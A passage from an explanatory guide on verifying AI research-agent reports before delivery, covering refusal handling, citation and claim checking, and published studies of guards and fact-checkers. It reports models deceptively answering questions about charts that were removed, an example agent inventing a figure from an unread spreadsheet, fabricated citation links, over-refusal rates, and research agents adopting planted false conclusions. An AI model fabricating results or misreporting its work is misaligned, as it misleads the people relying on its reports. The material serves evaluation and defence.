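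Sending the request to the same model again is rarely worthwhile, since it will usually get the same refusal and can cost money. In June, Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that arrive before any text, but on 24 September it resumed charging for three categories of these refusals, including biology.

### Preventing the empty report

The safest rule is to list the results that permit delivery and hold everything else. A script that looks for known failures will let an unfamiliar one through, which makes it fail open. For the nightly report, the developer could apply these rules:

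- Save the text in a temporary place until the stop reason arrives, which in a stream happens only near the end.
- Deliver the report only if the stop reason is "end_turn" and no other field records a refusal.
- Confirm that the report isn't empty and contains its final section, because Claude occasionally returns an empty reply with a normal stop reason.
- Check every model call in the run for refusals, including those by helper agents.
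- If any check fails, send the team a notice that the report is on hold, with the category of the refusal if there is one.

The third rule is useful even if no classifier ever blocks anything, because a report can also stop early when it reaches its length limit or fills the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. In both cases, the response comes back with the code 200.

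Refusals can distort measurements as well as reports. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, maintains a testing tool called Inspect. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that an unhandled refusal in Inspect typically scores zero, so it looks the same as a failed attempt. Inspect therefore has an optional setting that turns a refusal into an error and names its category. This approach suits unattended work because most software already has some way to detect errors. However, some agent programs catch every error around their model calls and carry on, which can hide the refusal again.

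## What can a safety gate tell us about the quality of a report?

Passing a safety gate is almost no evidence that a report is good, because the gate checks only for forbidden categories of content. A report on electric-car chargers can be false, be shallow, or answer the wrong question without falling into any of those categories, so a gate that is working correctly will let it through.

OpenAI measures safety and accuracy separately. In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public document on GPT-5.2's testing and safety, the "not_unsafe" measure is the share of answers that don't break OpenAI's content policies. To find factual errors, OpenAI used different prompts and a grading model with web access. The grader needed that access because it couldn't identify a wrong date, for example, from the answer alone.

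Before ChatGPT Images 2.0 shows a user a finished image, OpenAI checks whether it violates the company's policies. A map with a river in the wrong country would pass this check because the mistake doesn't violate a policy.

An accurate report can also fail the gate. A hospital might ask for a summary of how doctors treat nerve-agent poisoning, and a classifier might block the summary because of its subject. Accuracy could make a block more likely, since correct instructions for making a poison are more dangerous than wrong ones. Models make a similar mistake when they themselves refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI tests for that too, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra does it less often than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

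A small calculation shows how little a pass is worth. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 reports contain a serious factual error, and that a safety gate blocks 1% of all reports for reasons unrelated to accuracy. It blocks 2 of the faulty reports and 8 of the sound ones. Of the 990 reports it delivers, 198 are faulty, which is still 20%. (These numbers are invented.)

Errors and dangers sometimes overlap. A wrong dose in a medical report is both, and a gate with a rule on medical advice might stop it. But the gate would need medical knowledge, not just a list of forbidden subjects, to recognise that the dose is wrong.

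### Five kinds of evidence

It is more useful to sort a report's properties by the evidence a checker needs to judge them:

- The text alone is enough to judge format and length, to find most personal data, and to notice that the report contradicts itself.
- The cited sources are necessary to judge whether they support the claims.
- The trace is necessary to establish whether the agent opened a file or ran a test.
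- The outside world is necessary to judge whether a claim is true and still current.
- Expert judgment is necessary to decide whether the report covers what matters, leaves out nothing important and draws sound conclusions.

A report can have one of these properties without another. A claim can be supported by its source and still be false because the source is wrong. It can also be true even though its citation is bad, as with some of the altered citations in KPMG's report. And a report can be consistent throughout because the agent invented all of it.

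The trace, the record of what the agent did, is the easiest kind of evidence to overlook. The sentence "All 212 tests passed" reads the same whether or not the agent ran the tests, so a gate that receives only the text can't determine whether it's true. A more capable model may flag the sentence as suspicious, but it would still need the trace to confirm the suspicion.

A model can catch some false claims about the outside world using what it learned in training. This works for the boiling point of water but works badly for a price that changed last month, and research reports contain many claims about recent facts like that.

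### One report with six defects

Imagine that a city's transport office asks an agent whether free bus travel for teenagers would reduce car traffic. The office attaches a spreadsheet of last year's passenger counts and leaves the agent to work overnight. In the morning it receives this report:

> Free bus travel for teenagers would probably reduce car traffic. A trial in a nearby city cut car trips by 8%, according to the city's website. A journal article found that free fares also improve school attendance. A monthly youth pass now costs $30. Your spreadsheet shows that teenagers make up 22% of passengers on weekday afternoons. One mother, of 14 Mill Lane, told the council that she drives her sons to school because of the fare.

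The report is short, clear and sensible, and it has six defects. The link to the city's website is dead. The journal article exists, but it is about bus fares for pensioners and never mentions schools. The youth pass went up to $38 in January. The agent left out the largest study of the question, which found no effect on traffic because most of the teenagers who took the free bus had previously walked. The address is a private home. The spreadsheet never loaded, so the agent made up the 22%.

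| Defect | Safety gate | Check that could catch it | Why that check might still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead link | Passes it | Open the link | Some sites turn away automated visitors, so a good link can look dead |
| Real source that does not support the claim | Passes it | Compare the claim with the source | The checker may be able to open only a summary |
| Outdated price | Passes it | Search for a newer figure | Old pages may outnumber new ones |
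| Omitted contrary study | Passes it | Have an expert review the report, or run a fresh search | Nothing in the text points to the missing study |
| Private address | Can block or redact it | Search the text for personal data | The text may not show whether an address is a home or an office |
| Analysis of an unread file | Passes it | Compare the report with the trace | A file can load and the agent can still misread it |

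The safety gate catches one of the six defects, and only if its rules cover personal data. If it removes the address and delivers the rest, the office receives a report that has passed a safety check but still has five defects.

Checking the citations would catch the dead link and the article about pensioners. It would probably miss the old price, because a page that still lists the pass at $30 supports the claim. The omitted study could reverse the report's conclusion, and it is the hardest defect to find, because a checker who reads every word and opens every source may never come across it.

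### Answers about pictures that aren't there

OpenAI has found its models doing something very similar to making up the 22%. For the GPT-5 system card, it removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. An honest model should reply that it has no chart to look at. OpenAI's older o3 model gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

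OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation. It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for example by disabling a tool or removing an important part of the request, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish.

The improvement didn't carry over to later models. In December 2025, OpenAI published these rates of deceptive responses for the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

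| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict rules for the answer's format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

These appear to be the newest figures for missing images. OpenAI attributes the rise partly to prompts with strict instructions such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows them can't report that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 did so more often than GPT-5.1. This explanation is plausible, but it can't account for the whole rise, because the rate also rose by 20 percentage points under lenient rules.

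A quality gate that checks only format would make this problem worse, because it would pass an invented integer and reject the honest answer "I can't see a chart" as a formatting error. Developers who run agents unattended can at least add a field to the report template for listing files the agent could not read.

GPT-5.2's safety scores improved over the same period. On OpenAI's hard test prompts, it scored higher than GPT-5.1 in ten of eleven categories of unsafe content and tied in the other. OpenAI also measured a factual error rate below 1% in each of five fields, including finance and law, when the model could browse the web. A customer could not have predicted from either result that the model, when told to reply with a number, would usually answer a question about a missing chart.

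OpenAI has since used other tests of honesty. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes one that takes real conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply and labels the results automatically. This gives a better idea of how often deception happens in normal use, but normal use may include few missing files. For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI set tasks that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable and counted the final messages that failed to mention it. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed ten times as often as Astra. This test is very close to what research agents do, but OpenAI calls it "very simple", and the loss of a search tool may be easier for an agent to notice than the loss of one file out of thirty.

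This defect is fairly easy to catch because the trace records whether each file opened. A short program can compare the files a report discusses with the files that opened, without assessing the report's quality.

OpenAI has also tried a more ambitious check, a monitor that reads the model's private reasoning for signs of deception. On an internal set of conversations, OpenAI estimated its precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. The precision may well be lower in ordinary traffic if deception is rarer there. Such a monitor can catch problems that a file check can't, such as a model that reaches a doubtful answer in its reasoning and then presents it as certain. But it seems unnecessarily complicated for checking whether a model opened a spreadsheet.

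### A system that checks safety and quality together

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepResearchGuard, a system that checks a research agent's work at four stages instead of using a single safety gate at the end. It looks for both kinds of fault. The researchers work at universities in the United States, Japan and China, so they had no product to sell, but they were testing their own design.

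The input guard checks the user's request, the plan guard checks the agent's research plan, the research guard checks each source, and the output guard checks the draft report. Each guard is a language model, by default OpenAI's o4-mini, that first looks up similar cases from earlier runs. The input, plan and output guards then assign the text a category and a severity from 1 to 3. At severity 3, the system stops or, for a plan, may ask for a new one. At severity 1 or 2, it edits the text and continues. If a guard's confidence falls below a threshold, which the system raises when a run looks risky, a person decides.

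The guards rate quality at the research and output stages. The research guard rates each source from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, authority and timeliness, and averages the ratings. It gives a malicious source the lowest score and a warning label, but the source still goes to the model that writes the report. The output guard rates the draft from 1 to 5 for coherence, credibility, safety, depth and breadth, and averages those ratings too. The severity level determines whether the user receives the report, while the quality scores go into a separate guard report for the user to read.

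An average like this can hide a serious fault. A report that gets 5 for coherence, 5 for safety, 4 for depth, 4 for breadth and 2 for credibility averages 4.0. Safety makes up a fifth of the total, so a high safety score raises the average of a badly sourced report, even on a harmless topic such as bus fares.

To test the system, Huang and colleagues assembled DRSafeBench, a set of 828 requests. They chose harmful and harmless requests from existing safety tests, keeping only those that called for real research, and had o4-mini spoil some of the harmless ones with typos, broken formatting or impossibly large demands. They then ran five models with and without the guards. In the table, "defended" is the defense success rate, roughly the share of bad requests that the system handled safely, and "over-refused" is the share of harmless requests it refused.

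| Model | Defended, without guards | Defended, with guards | Over-refused, without guards | Over-refused, with guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 54.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.4% | 61.0% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.7% | 58.1% | 15.2% | 6.6% |
| o4-mini | 32.4% | 53.7% | 13.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 47.3% | 57.4% | 15.7% | 6.2% |

The average defense rate rose by 16.5 percentage points, from about 40% to 57%. Over-refusal fell for every model except GPT-4o, which is a good result because stricter systems usually refuse more. The guarded systems still failed on more than 40% of bad requests. All five models are now old, and using GPT-5 as a stronger guard in place of o4-mini raised the defense rate for o4-mini's own research from 53.7% to 62.5%.

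When Huang and colleagues added the guards to o4-mini one at a time, the input guard, which runs before the agent writes anything, contributed 12.7 of the 21.3 points gained, and the output guard contributed 3.6. The last guard can catch only what the others have missed, so its small contribution doesn't show that an output gate is useless. But the output guard also missed between 41% and 61% of the bad reports, depending on the model, while wrongly flagging at most 6% of the good ones.

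The research guard did even worse at detecting bad sources. In the paper's results table, the best model caught 35% of them and o4-mini caught 12%, though the paper's text gives the best result as 29%, from a different model. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to improve quality, because a report's accuracy depends heavily on its sources.

### Accuracy or a good impression?

Reports from the guarded systems also received higher quality scores. For o4-mini, the overall score rose by 0.61 points, or about 15%, as the researchers added guards. Some of this may be real improvement. The plan guard raised the depth score more than any other guard did, and a better plan could easily lead to a deeper report.

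But the scores probably measure a model's impression of a report more than the report's accuracy. They come from the output guard, which is part of the system under test and may already have edited the text it is scoring. DRSafeBench is a collection of requests and contains no finished reports with known errors, so the credibility scores can't be checked against it. A credibility score of 4 means that a language model found the report credible, and language models have biases when they judge text.

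KPMG's report on AI agents, with its 45 citations, would probably have made a good impression on a grader that didn't open them.

In the comparison of guard models, GPT-5 was the best guard for safety, but the reports guarded by o4-mini got the highest overall quality score. If each guard model scored the reports from its own runs, as it normally does in this system, the grader changed along with the guard, and higher scores could mean either better reports or more lenient scoring.

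Huang and colleagues chose ratings because open research questions rarely have a single correct answer. That is a fair reason to rate depth and breadth, on which two experts could disagree, but a weaker reason to rate a claim such as the price of a bus pass, which has a correct answer.

Researchers could test what the scores measure by taking a set of sound reports, planting one defect in each and scoring both versions. If the credibility score falls for a dead link but stays the same when the trace shows that the agent never opened its spreadsheet, the grader is checking links but not the trace. If the score stays the same in both cases, it is mostly measuring style.

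### How far checking lags behind writing

A broader survey suggests that the evidence needed for such checks is often unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined AI systems that do scientific research, mainly in computing, and narrowed 125 candidates to 24 systems that can run. Of these, 83% have public code, but only 38% come with the execution traces or random seeds (the starting numbers that make a program repeat the same random choices) needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% report any method for checking that a result is new.

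That leaves about 15 of the 24 systems for which an outsider has neither seeds nor traces. A reader can inspect the program that produced a paper, but often can't establish what it did during that run. For example, an agent may have tried an experiment forty times and reported the best result, and the paper would look the same as if it had tried once.

The sample is small, and Ding and colleagues warn that their percentages are only a rough guide. When a second person classified the same systems, the two raters agreed less often about novelty checks than about which files were public. The survey covers only what developers publish, but a company's own gate can use unpublished traces, so the gap may be smaller inside a commercial product than the survey suggests.

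Nine of the systems ran a full research loop, in which the results of one experiment determine the next. In seven, the loop only re-ran experiments mechanically. Another system's developers claimed that it validated its results, but offered no outside check. The only system with external validation inside the loop was built before agents used language models.

Ding and colleagues find that results are more trustworthy when a program can check them. Lean, a proof assistant, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules. FunSearch, which uses a language model to write programs for mathematical problems, runs each program and scores the result. A persuasive explanation can't change the outcome of either check. By contrast, when the language model GPT-4 judged the results of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, it could not reliably tell correct ones from flawed ones. GPT-4 dates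 from 2023 and newer models are much better, but they still need evidence to judge from.

No program can verify a whole report on bus fares the way Lean verifies a proof, but some parts of the report are nearly as easy to check. For example, a program can look in the trace to see whether the spreadsheet loaded, without reading the report's argument.

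## How can claims and citations be checked before delivery?

Checking a cited sentence means finding out whether the cited address exists, whether the agent opened the page, whether the page supports the sentence, and whether the sentence is true according to other sources. The later checks generally take more work, and a sentence can pass the first three and still be false.

The imaginary report on free bus travel included the sentence "A trial in a nearby city cut car trips by 8%", with a dead link to the city's website. To check it, a gate would need the following:

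| Question | Evidence needed | Work per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the address exist? | The report | One web request |
| Did the agent open the page? | The report and the trace | A comparison of two lists |
| Does the page support the sentence? | The text of the page | A model reads one page |
| Is the sentence true? | Other sources | A model runs several searches and reads several pages |

Comparing two lists takes less computing than requesting a web page, but it requires the trace, which many gates never receive. Any gate with internet access can test a link.

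### Does the cited address exist?

A program can test a link without a model by requesting the address and reading the status code. For the bus sentence the code is 404, which means the server has no such page, so the gate returns the report to the agent.

A link can be dead because the page's owner removed it or because the agent invented the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to tell these cases apart. They counted a link as dead if the server returned an error or didn't respond, and as "hallucinated" if the archive also had no copy from any date. They didn't count links that returned a 403 error as dead, because that code often means only that the site blocks automated visitors.

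This test covered the answers that ten systems had given to DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Two were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, and the other eight were language models with a search tool. The paper's abstract gives 53,090 links, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.

| System | Links | Dead | Dead, with no archived copy |
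|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
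| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |

Gemini's agent gave about 113 links per question, of which typically around 15 probably never existed. OpenAI's agent gave about 41, including one or two that probably never existed.

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent a larger share of their links than simpler systems do, 10.7% against 4.8%. This is a finding about one product, because Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. The researchers also call their rates lower bounds, which seems too confident because the archive used to check the links is incomplete, and a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it counts as hallucinated.

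In a second sample, three somewhat newer models answered questions from 32 professional and academic fields and produced 168,021 links, of which 8.2% were dead. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare. A developer who tests a gate on one subject could therefore badly misjudge how many dead links to expect in another.

Dead links are fairly easy to repair. Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that labels a link as live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. They gave it to three models as a tool for checking and replacing their own links, and tested the models on 435 questions. The share of dead links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's software didn't allow Gemini to search and use the tool at the same time, so Gemini wrote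 its answer first and checked the links in a separate step. That is close to how an output gate works, and Gemini's final answers had the smallest share of dead links.

These figures leave out links that the program labeled unknown because a site blocked it or replied ambiguously. These links made up about 20% of those that GPT-5.1 and Claude proposed and 10% of Gemini's. The researchers opened 600 unknown links in a real browser and found 11% dead. If the final answers had a similar mix, the true share of dead links for GPT-5.1 and Claude was probably nearer 3% than 1%, which is still a large improvement.

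The model also has to act on the tool's results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, ran the check and then proposed the same bad links again, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. Of its final links, 7.5% were still not live. A gate should therefore retest the links after each revision and stop after a few rounds.

An agent told to supply a working link can replace a dead one with any live page on roughly the right subject. Rao and colleagues measured whether the new links worked, but not whether the pages supported the claims. In the bus report, the agent replaces the dead link with a working page on the city's website.

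### Did the agent open the page?

An agent can cite a real page without having read it, because the model may remember a well-known address from its training or copy one from a list of search results without opening it. A reviewer can check the agent's trace to see whether it opened the page.

*Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, Renmin University of China, 2026) describes PTAH, a system in which several agents plan, research and write an illustrated report. In the research stage, every cited address must exactly match one that the system retrieved and accessed, a rule that an ordinary program can enforce. A verifier agent, which is a language model, then checks whether the findings agree with the retrieved pages, and the system sends failed work back for revision before any writing starts.

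PTAH's citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, as judged by a language model, was 87.5% with its verifier and 30.3% without it. This difference doesn't measure the effect of the address rule alone, because removing the verifier also removed every other check. Without the verifier, the system became so unstable that only 68 of the 100 runs produced a report, and it made fewer than half as many searches. Zhang and colleagues found that the remaining errors were mostly small mismatches between a claim and its source, which the address rule can't detect.

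An agent may not have read the full text of a page that the trace lists as accessed. PTAH's search tool downloads a page, has a model summarise it and passes the summary to the agent, so the agent could cite the page and miss a qualification that the summary left out. An exact match between cited and accessed addresses can also fail for harmless reasons, such as a tracking code at the end of an address, so the developer needs to standardise the addresses in both lists before comparing them.

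Preventing invented links is better than catching them afterward. Rao and colleagues suggest allowing a model to cite only pages it has visited. They suspect that OpenAI's agent has such a restriction, which would explain its low rate of invented links, but they couldn't confirm this from outside the company.

The trace of the bus report shows that the agent did open the new page.

### Does the page support the sentence?

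According to the city's page, car trips *to school* fell by 8%. The agent's sentence is about all car trips, a much broader claim. To notice this, a checker has to find the relevant passage and compare it with the sentence, including words like "to school" that limit what a number applies to. The gate returns the report again, and the agent changes the sentence to "A trial in a nearby city cut car trips to school by 8%."

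Published scores for this kind of check can be too high. Rao and colleagues point out that DeepResearch Bench reports citation accuracy of 78–94% for various systems but assumes that the cited pages can be retrieved. For example, if 13% of a system's links are invented and 90% of its working links support their claims, only about 78% of all its citations lead to a supporting page.

The check also has two limits that more careful reading can't fix. It skips sentences without a citation, and it doesn't test whether the cited page is correct, so the bus sentence passes even if the city's figure is wrong.

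### How to split a report into claims

A checker that goes beyond citations first needs a list of statements to check. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that covers both cited and uncited statements. The researchers designed it to compare research products, but a gate could use it too.

A model first divides the report into parts, keeping each heading with the text below it. For each part, an agent picks out the main statements that public sources could confirm, especially those about numbers, events, dates, places and people. It searches the web for evidence on each one. It also keeps the surrounding text and the original request, because a statement such as "it fell by 8%" means nothing alone. Finally it gives each statement a label, with the evidence and its reasoning:

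- "Right" means that the statement matches reliable public information.
- "Wrong" means that reliable sources contradict it, or that it mixes accurate and inaccurate content.
- "Unknown" means that the agent found too little evidence, or could confirm only part of the statement.

StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar system that breaks a text into separate points and labels each one "support", "refute" or "doubtful". StepFun uses it to produce training data rather than to check reports before delivery.

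The size of the pieces being checked affects the result. If a report says "The trial began in 2024 and cut car trips to school by 8%" and only the percentage is wrong, the whole sentence is "Wrong" under these rules. Splitting it into two claims, one right and one wrong, shows the agent what to fix. But splitting can introduce errors, for instance by separating a number from the condition it depends on.

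For the bus sentence, the checker searches beyond the city's page and finds a later review by the regional auditor, who discovered a mistake in the original traffic counts and put the fall at 3%. The checker therefore marks the sentence "Wrong", even though it matches its source.

Wang and colleagues applied their method to 900 reports, 100 from each of nine commercial systems, nearly all collected in August and September 2025. The table gives the average counts per report.

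| System | Statements checked | Wrong | Unknown | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 77% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76% |
| OpenAI | 46.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 37.5 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 72% |
| Doubao | 80.8 | 7.4 | 17.2 | 70% |
| Grok 4 | 47.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 61% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 59% |

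The labels are themselves uncertain. Four experts labeled 80 of the statements and agreed with the checker on 73%. One expert, with help from GPT-5.2, then reviewed 20 of the disagreements and sided with the checker in 70% of them. This suggests that the checker is right about more than 73% of the statements, but nobody reviewed the ones where the experts and the checker agreed, and both could be wrong about some of those. The comparison also merged "Wrong" and "Unknown" into one negative label, so it doesn't show how well the checker distinguishes false statements from unconfirmed ones.

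### What should a gate do with "Unknown"?

Reports averaged about 56 checked statements across the nine systems, of which 39 were right, 5 were wrong and 12 were unknown. The unknown statements are the bigger practical problem because there are more than twice as many of them as wrong ones, and it is less obvious how to handle them.

A gate that treats "Unknown" as wrong will send back almost every report, but treating it as right will let through many made-up claims. An invented detail about an obscure subject is the kind of claim that a search can neither confirm nor refute.

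Acting on the reason for the label makes more sense. If a website blocked the checker, the claim may still be correct, and the gate can try another route to the page. If the claim comes from a private file, such as the transport office's spreadsheet, a web search won't confirm it, so the gate should compare it with the file. If the checker could reach the relevant sources but found no support for the claim, the gate should return it to the agent, which can supply a source, weaken the claim or delete it.

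Some claims will still be unknown after that. If the report's conclusion depends on one of them, holding the report is reasonable. If the claim is only a minor detail, the gate can deliver the report with a visible note that it could not confirm the claim. The note has to be next to the claim, because readers can't tell from a general warning at the top which of 56 statements to doubt.

An agent can eliminate every "Unknown" by removing whatever is difficult to check, so a gate that rewards a high share of right answers may get short reports full of easily checked facts. DeepSeek's reports averaged only four unknown statements, but they also had the fewest statements of any system, and they scored lowest on Wang and colleagues' separate measure of quality.

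### How accurately can specialists judge claims?

Measuring a truth checker requires a set of claims with known answers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts can supply those answers. The researchers, at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each proposed research questions within their own specialty, had AI agents write reports on them, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. They then judged about 40 important or risky claims from each report.

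Roughly a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The final test set had 143 of these. The researchers had altered 120 to contain an error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a conclusion that went beyond the evidence, and had confirmed that the other 23 were correct. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The specialists checked claims in their own fields, in reports they had chosen, with money at stake. Working alone, they judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Marking every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of the claims were planted errors. The specialists must have missed between 33 and 56 of those errors, depending on how many of the 23 correct claims they misjudged.

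The result probably doesn't carry over directly to ordinary reports, where false claims are less common. In the test, 27% of the claims were unsupported, not counting the altered ones. But the result means that a benchmark can't simply treat one expert's label as the truth.

Huang and colleagues therefore made the labels open to revision, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. A checking agent judges every claim.
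2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. A specialist compares that evidence with the reasons for the current label and changes the label only if the agent's case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the agent against the revised labels.

They ran three rounds of this, with a stronger agent each time. The labels' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The specialists had no information about how good each agent was, and they didn't just defer to it. In the first round, they switched to the correct answer on 32 of the 40 claims that they had got wrong and the agent had got right. They switched to the wrong answer on only 4 of the 23 claims that they had got right and the agent had got wrong. Both had been wrong on another 16 claims, and the audit corrected none of them.

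Judging a specific objection seems to be much easier than searching for errors with no hint of where they are, and it is also quicker. The whole benchmark took over 400 hours of expert work. On the test set, the first unaided round took 65.5% of the experts' time, and the three audit rounds together took 34.5%.

### How well does a checking agent do?

Huang and colleagues also built a checker, DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report for context, plans several searches, summarises the documents it finds and then generates detailed follow-up questions about each one. If the evidence is insufficient, it searches again. They compared it with other checkers on 621 claims from 15 reports, counting both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. In the table, all the checkers except the last use GPT-4.1.

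| Checker | Accuracy | Share of passed claims that were supported | Share of supported claims that it passed | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% | Not given |

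SAFE, an older tool, judges a claim from the short snippets a search engine returns. It rejected most of the supported claims, because evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a whole document. GPT-Researcher reads more but accepted nearly every claim, and a third of those it accepted were unsupported.

DeepFact-Eval's score is partly circular, because two versions of it served as the agents in the second and third audit rounds and so helped write the labels it was later scored against. Specialists had to approve each change, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Its accuracy was similar on two older sets of claims that other researchers had labeled, at 84.6% and 82.0%. Huang and colleagues raise these figures to about 94% by re-examining the cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the published label. Reviewing only the disagreements can hardly lower a score, so the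 original figures are safer to use.

A checker that is 83% accurate per claim can still wrongly reject at least one claim in most reports, because a report contains many claims. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected 11.8% of supported claims. At that rate, a checker would flag about five claims in a report of 40 supported claims. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags none is 0.882^40, or less than 1%. A gate that blocks a report whenever the checker rejects a claim would therefore block nearly every such report.

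The gate should therefore treat a flag as an objection rather than a verdict. It can send the claim back to the agent with the checker's evidence, much as the specialists received it in the audits, and hold the report only if the claim matters and the objection is still valid after the agent responds.

Cost also limits how often anyone will run the truth check. At $1.16 per claim, checking the average report of 56 statements would cost about $65. Checking ten claims at a time lowers the cost to about $12 but reduces accuracy to 76%. Models have become cheaper and better since GPT-4.1, so the truth check probably costs less now, but it will remain far more expensive than requesting a link. A developer can save money by running the cheap checks on every sentence and the truth check only on the claims the conclusion depends on.

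### When the checker searches the same sources

A truth check assumes that the other sources are more reliable than the report. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one of those sources is false but looks credible. They gave research agents 100 tasks and counted how many final reports adopted a particular false conclusion. None did when the search results contained no misleading document, but an average of 54.7% did when one was included, across six combinations of open-source agent and language model.

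Two defences were then tested on one of the agents, DeerFlow, using three language models. The first was a warning, given before the research began, to treat findings as unverified until primary or independent sources confirmed them. The other was a check of the finished report, in which a second agent searched for evidence on each claim and corrected the report. The ranges cover the three models.

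| Defence | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Warning before research | 37–57% |
| Claim-by-claim check afterwards | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The check afterwards did better than the warning at best and about the same at worst. Using both gave the lowest rates for two of the models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 57% with the warning, 58% with the check and 62% with both. These percentages apply when a misleading document is already among the search results, so they don't measure how often agents go wrong in normal use.

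The check failed so often partly because the second agent used the same language model and searched the same documents, including the misleading one. Zhu and colleagues did this to keep the conditions equal. The second agent could look up a false claim, find the document it came from and count that document as confirmation.

The same thing can happen to the bus sentence even if nobody intends to deceive. Suppose the auditor's review is hard to find, and the checker's search returns two local news stories instead. Both give the 8% figure because both reporters took it from the city's press release. The checker now has three pages that agree, so it labels the sentence "Right", although all three depend on one faulty count.

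A more capable checker may not help if it finds the same pages as a weaker one. When Huang and colleagues had agents audit each other, the weaker agent audited the stronger one about as well as the stronger audited the weaker. They concluded that the available evidence, rather than the auditor's skill in weighing it, limited the audits.

What the checker is asked may matter too. Zhu and colleagues kept a misleading document only if five models with web search all identified it as misleading when asked about that document alone. The three models that later adopted the false conclusions as research agents were all among those five. It may therefore help to have the checker assess the source as well as the claim.

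A developer can also forbid the checker from counting the cited page, or any page that only repeats it, as independent evidence. For the bus sentence, that would rule out the city's page and both news stories. If the checker finds nothing else, the correct label is "Unknown", not "Right". Checking with a different search engine might turn up the auditor's review, though two search engines often index the same popular pages.

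### What a list of claims leaves out

A claim-by-claim checker can't flag evidence that a report leaves out, because it checks only the sentences in the report. Suppose the bus sentence now gives the auditor's figure of 3%, the link leads to the auditor's review, and every other claim is true. The report would pass, even though it leaves out the large study that found no effect on traffic.

Wang and colleagues' results show that systems with relatively accurate reports can still score poorly for overall quality. Manus had the highest share of correct statements among the nine systems and DeepSeek had the third highest, but they had the two lowest quality scores, 5.95 out of 10 for Manus and 5.25 for DeepSeek. They also had the two lowest scores for coverage, which is how much of the subject a report deals with. A language model gave these scores without judging factual accuracy, so they are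 only a rough guide to what was missing.

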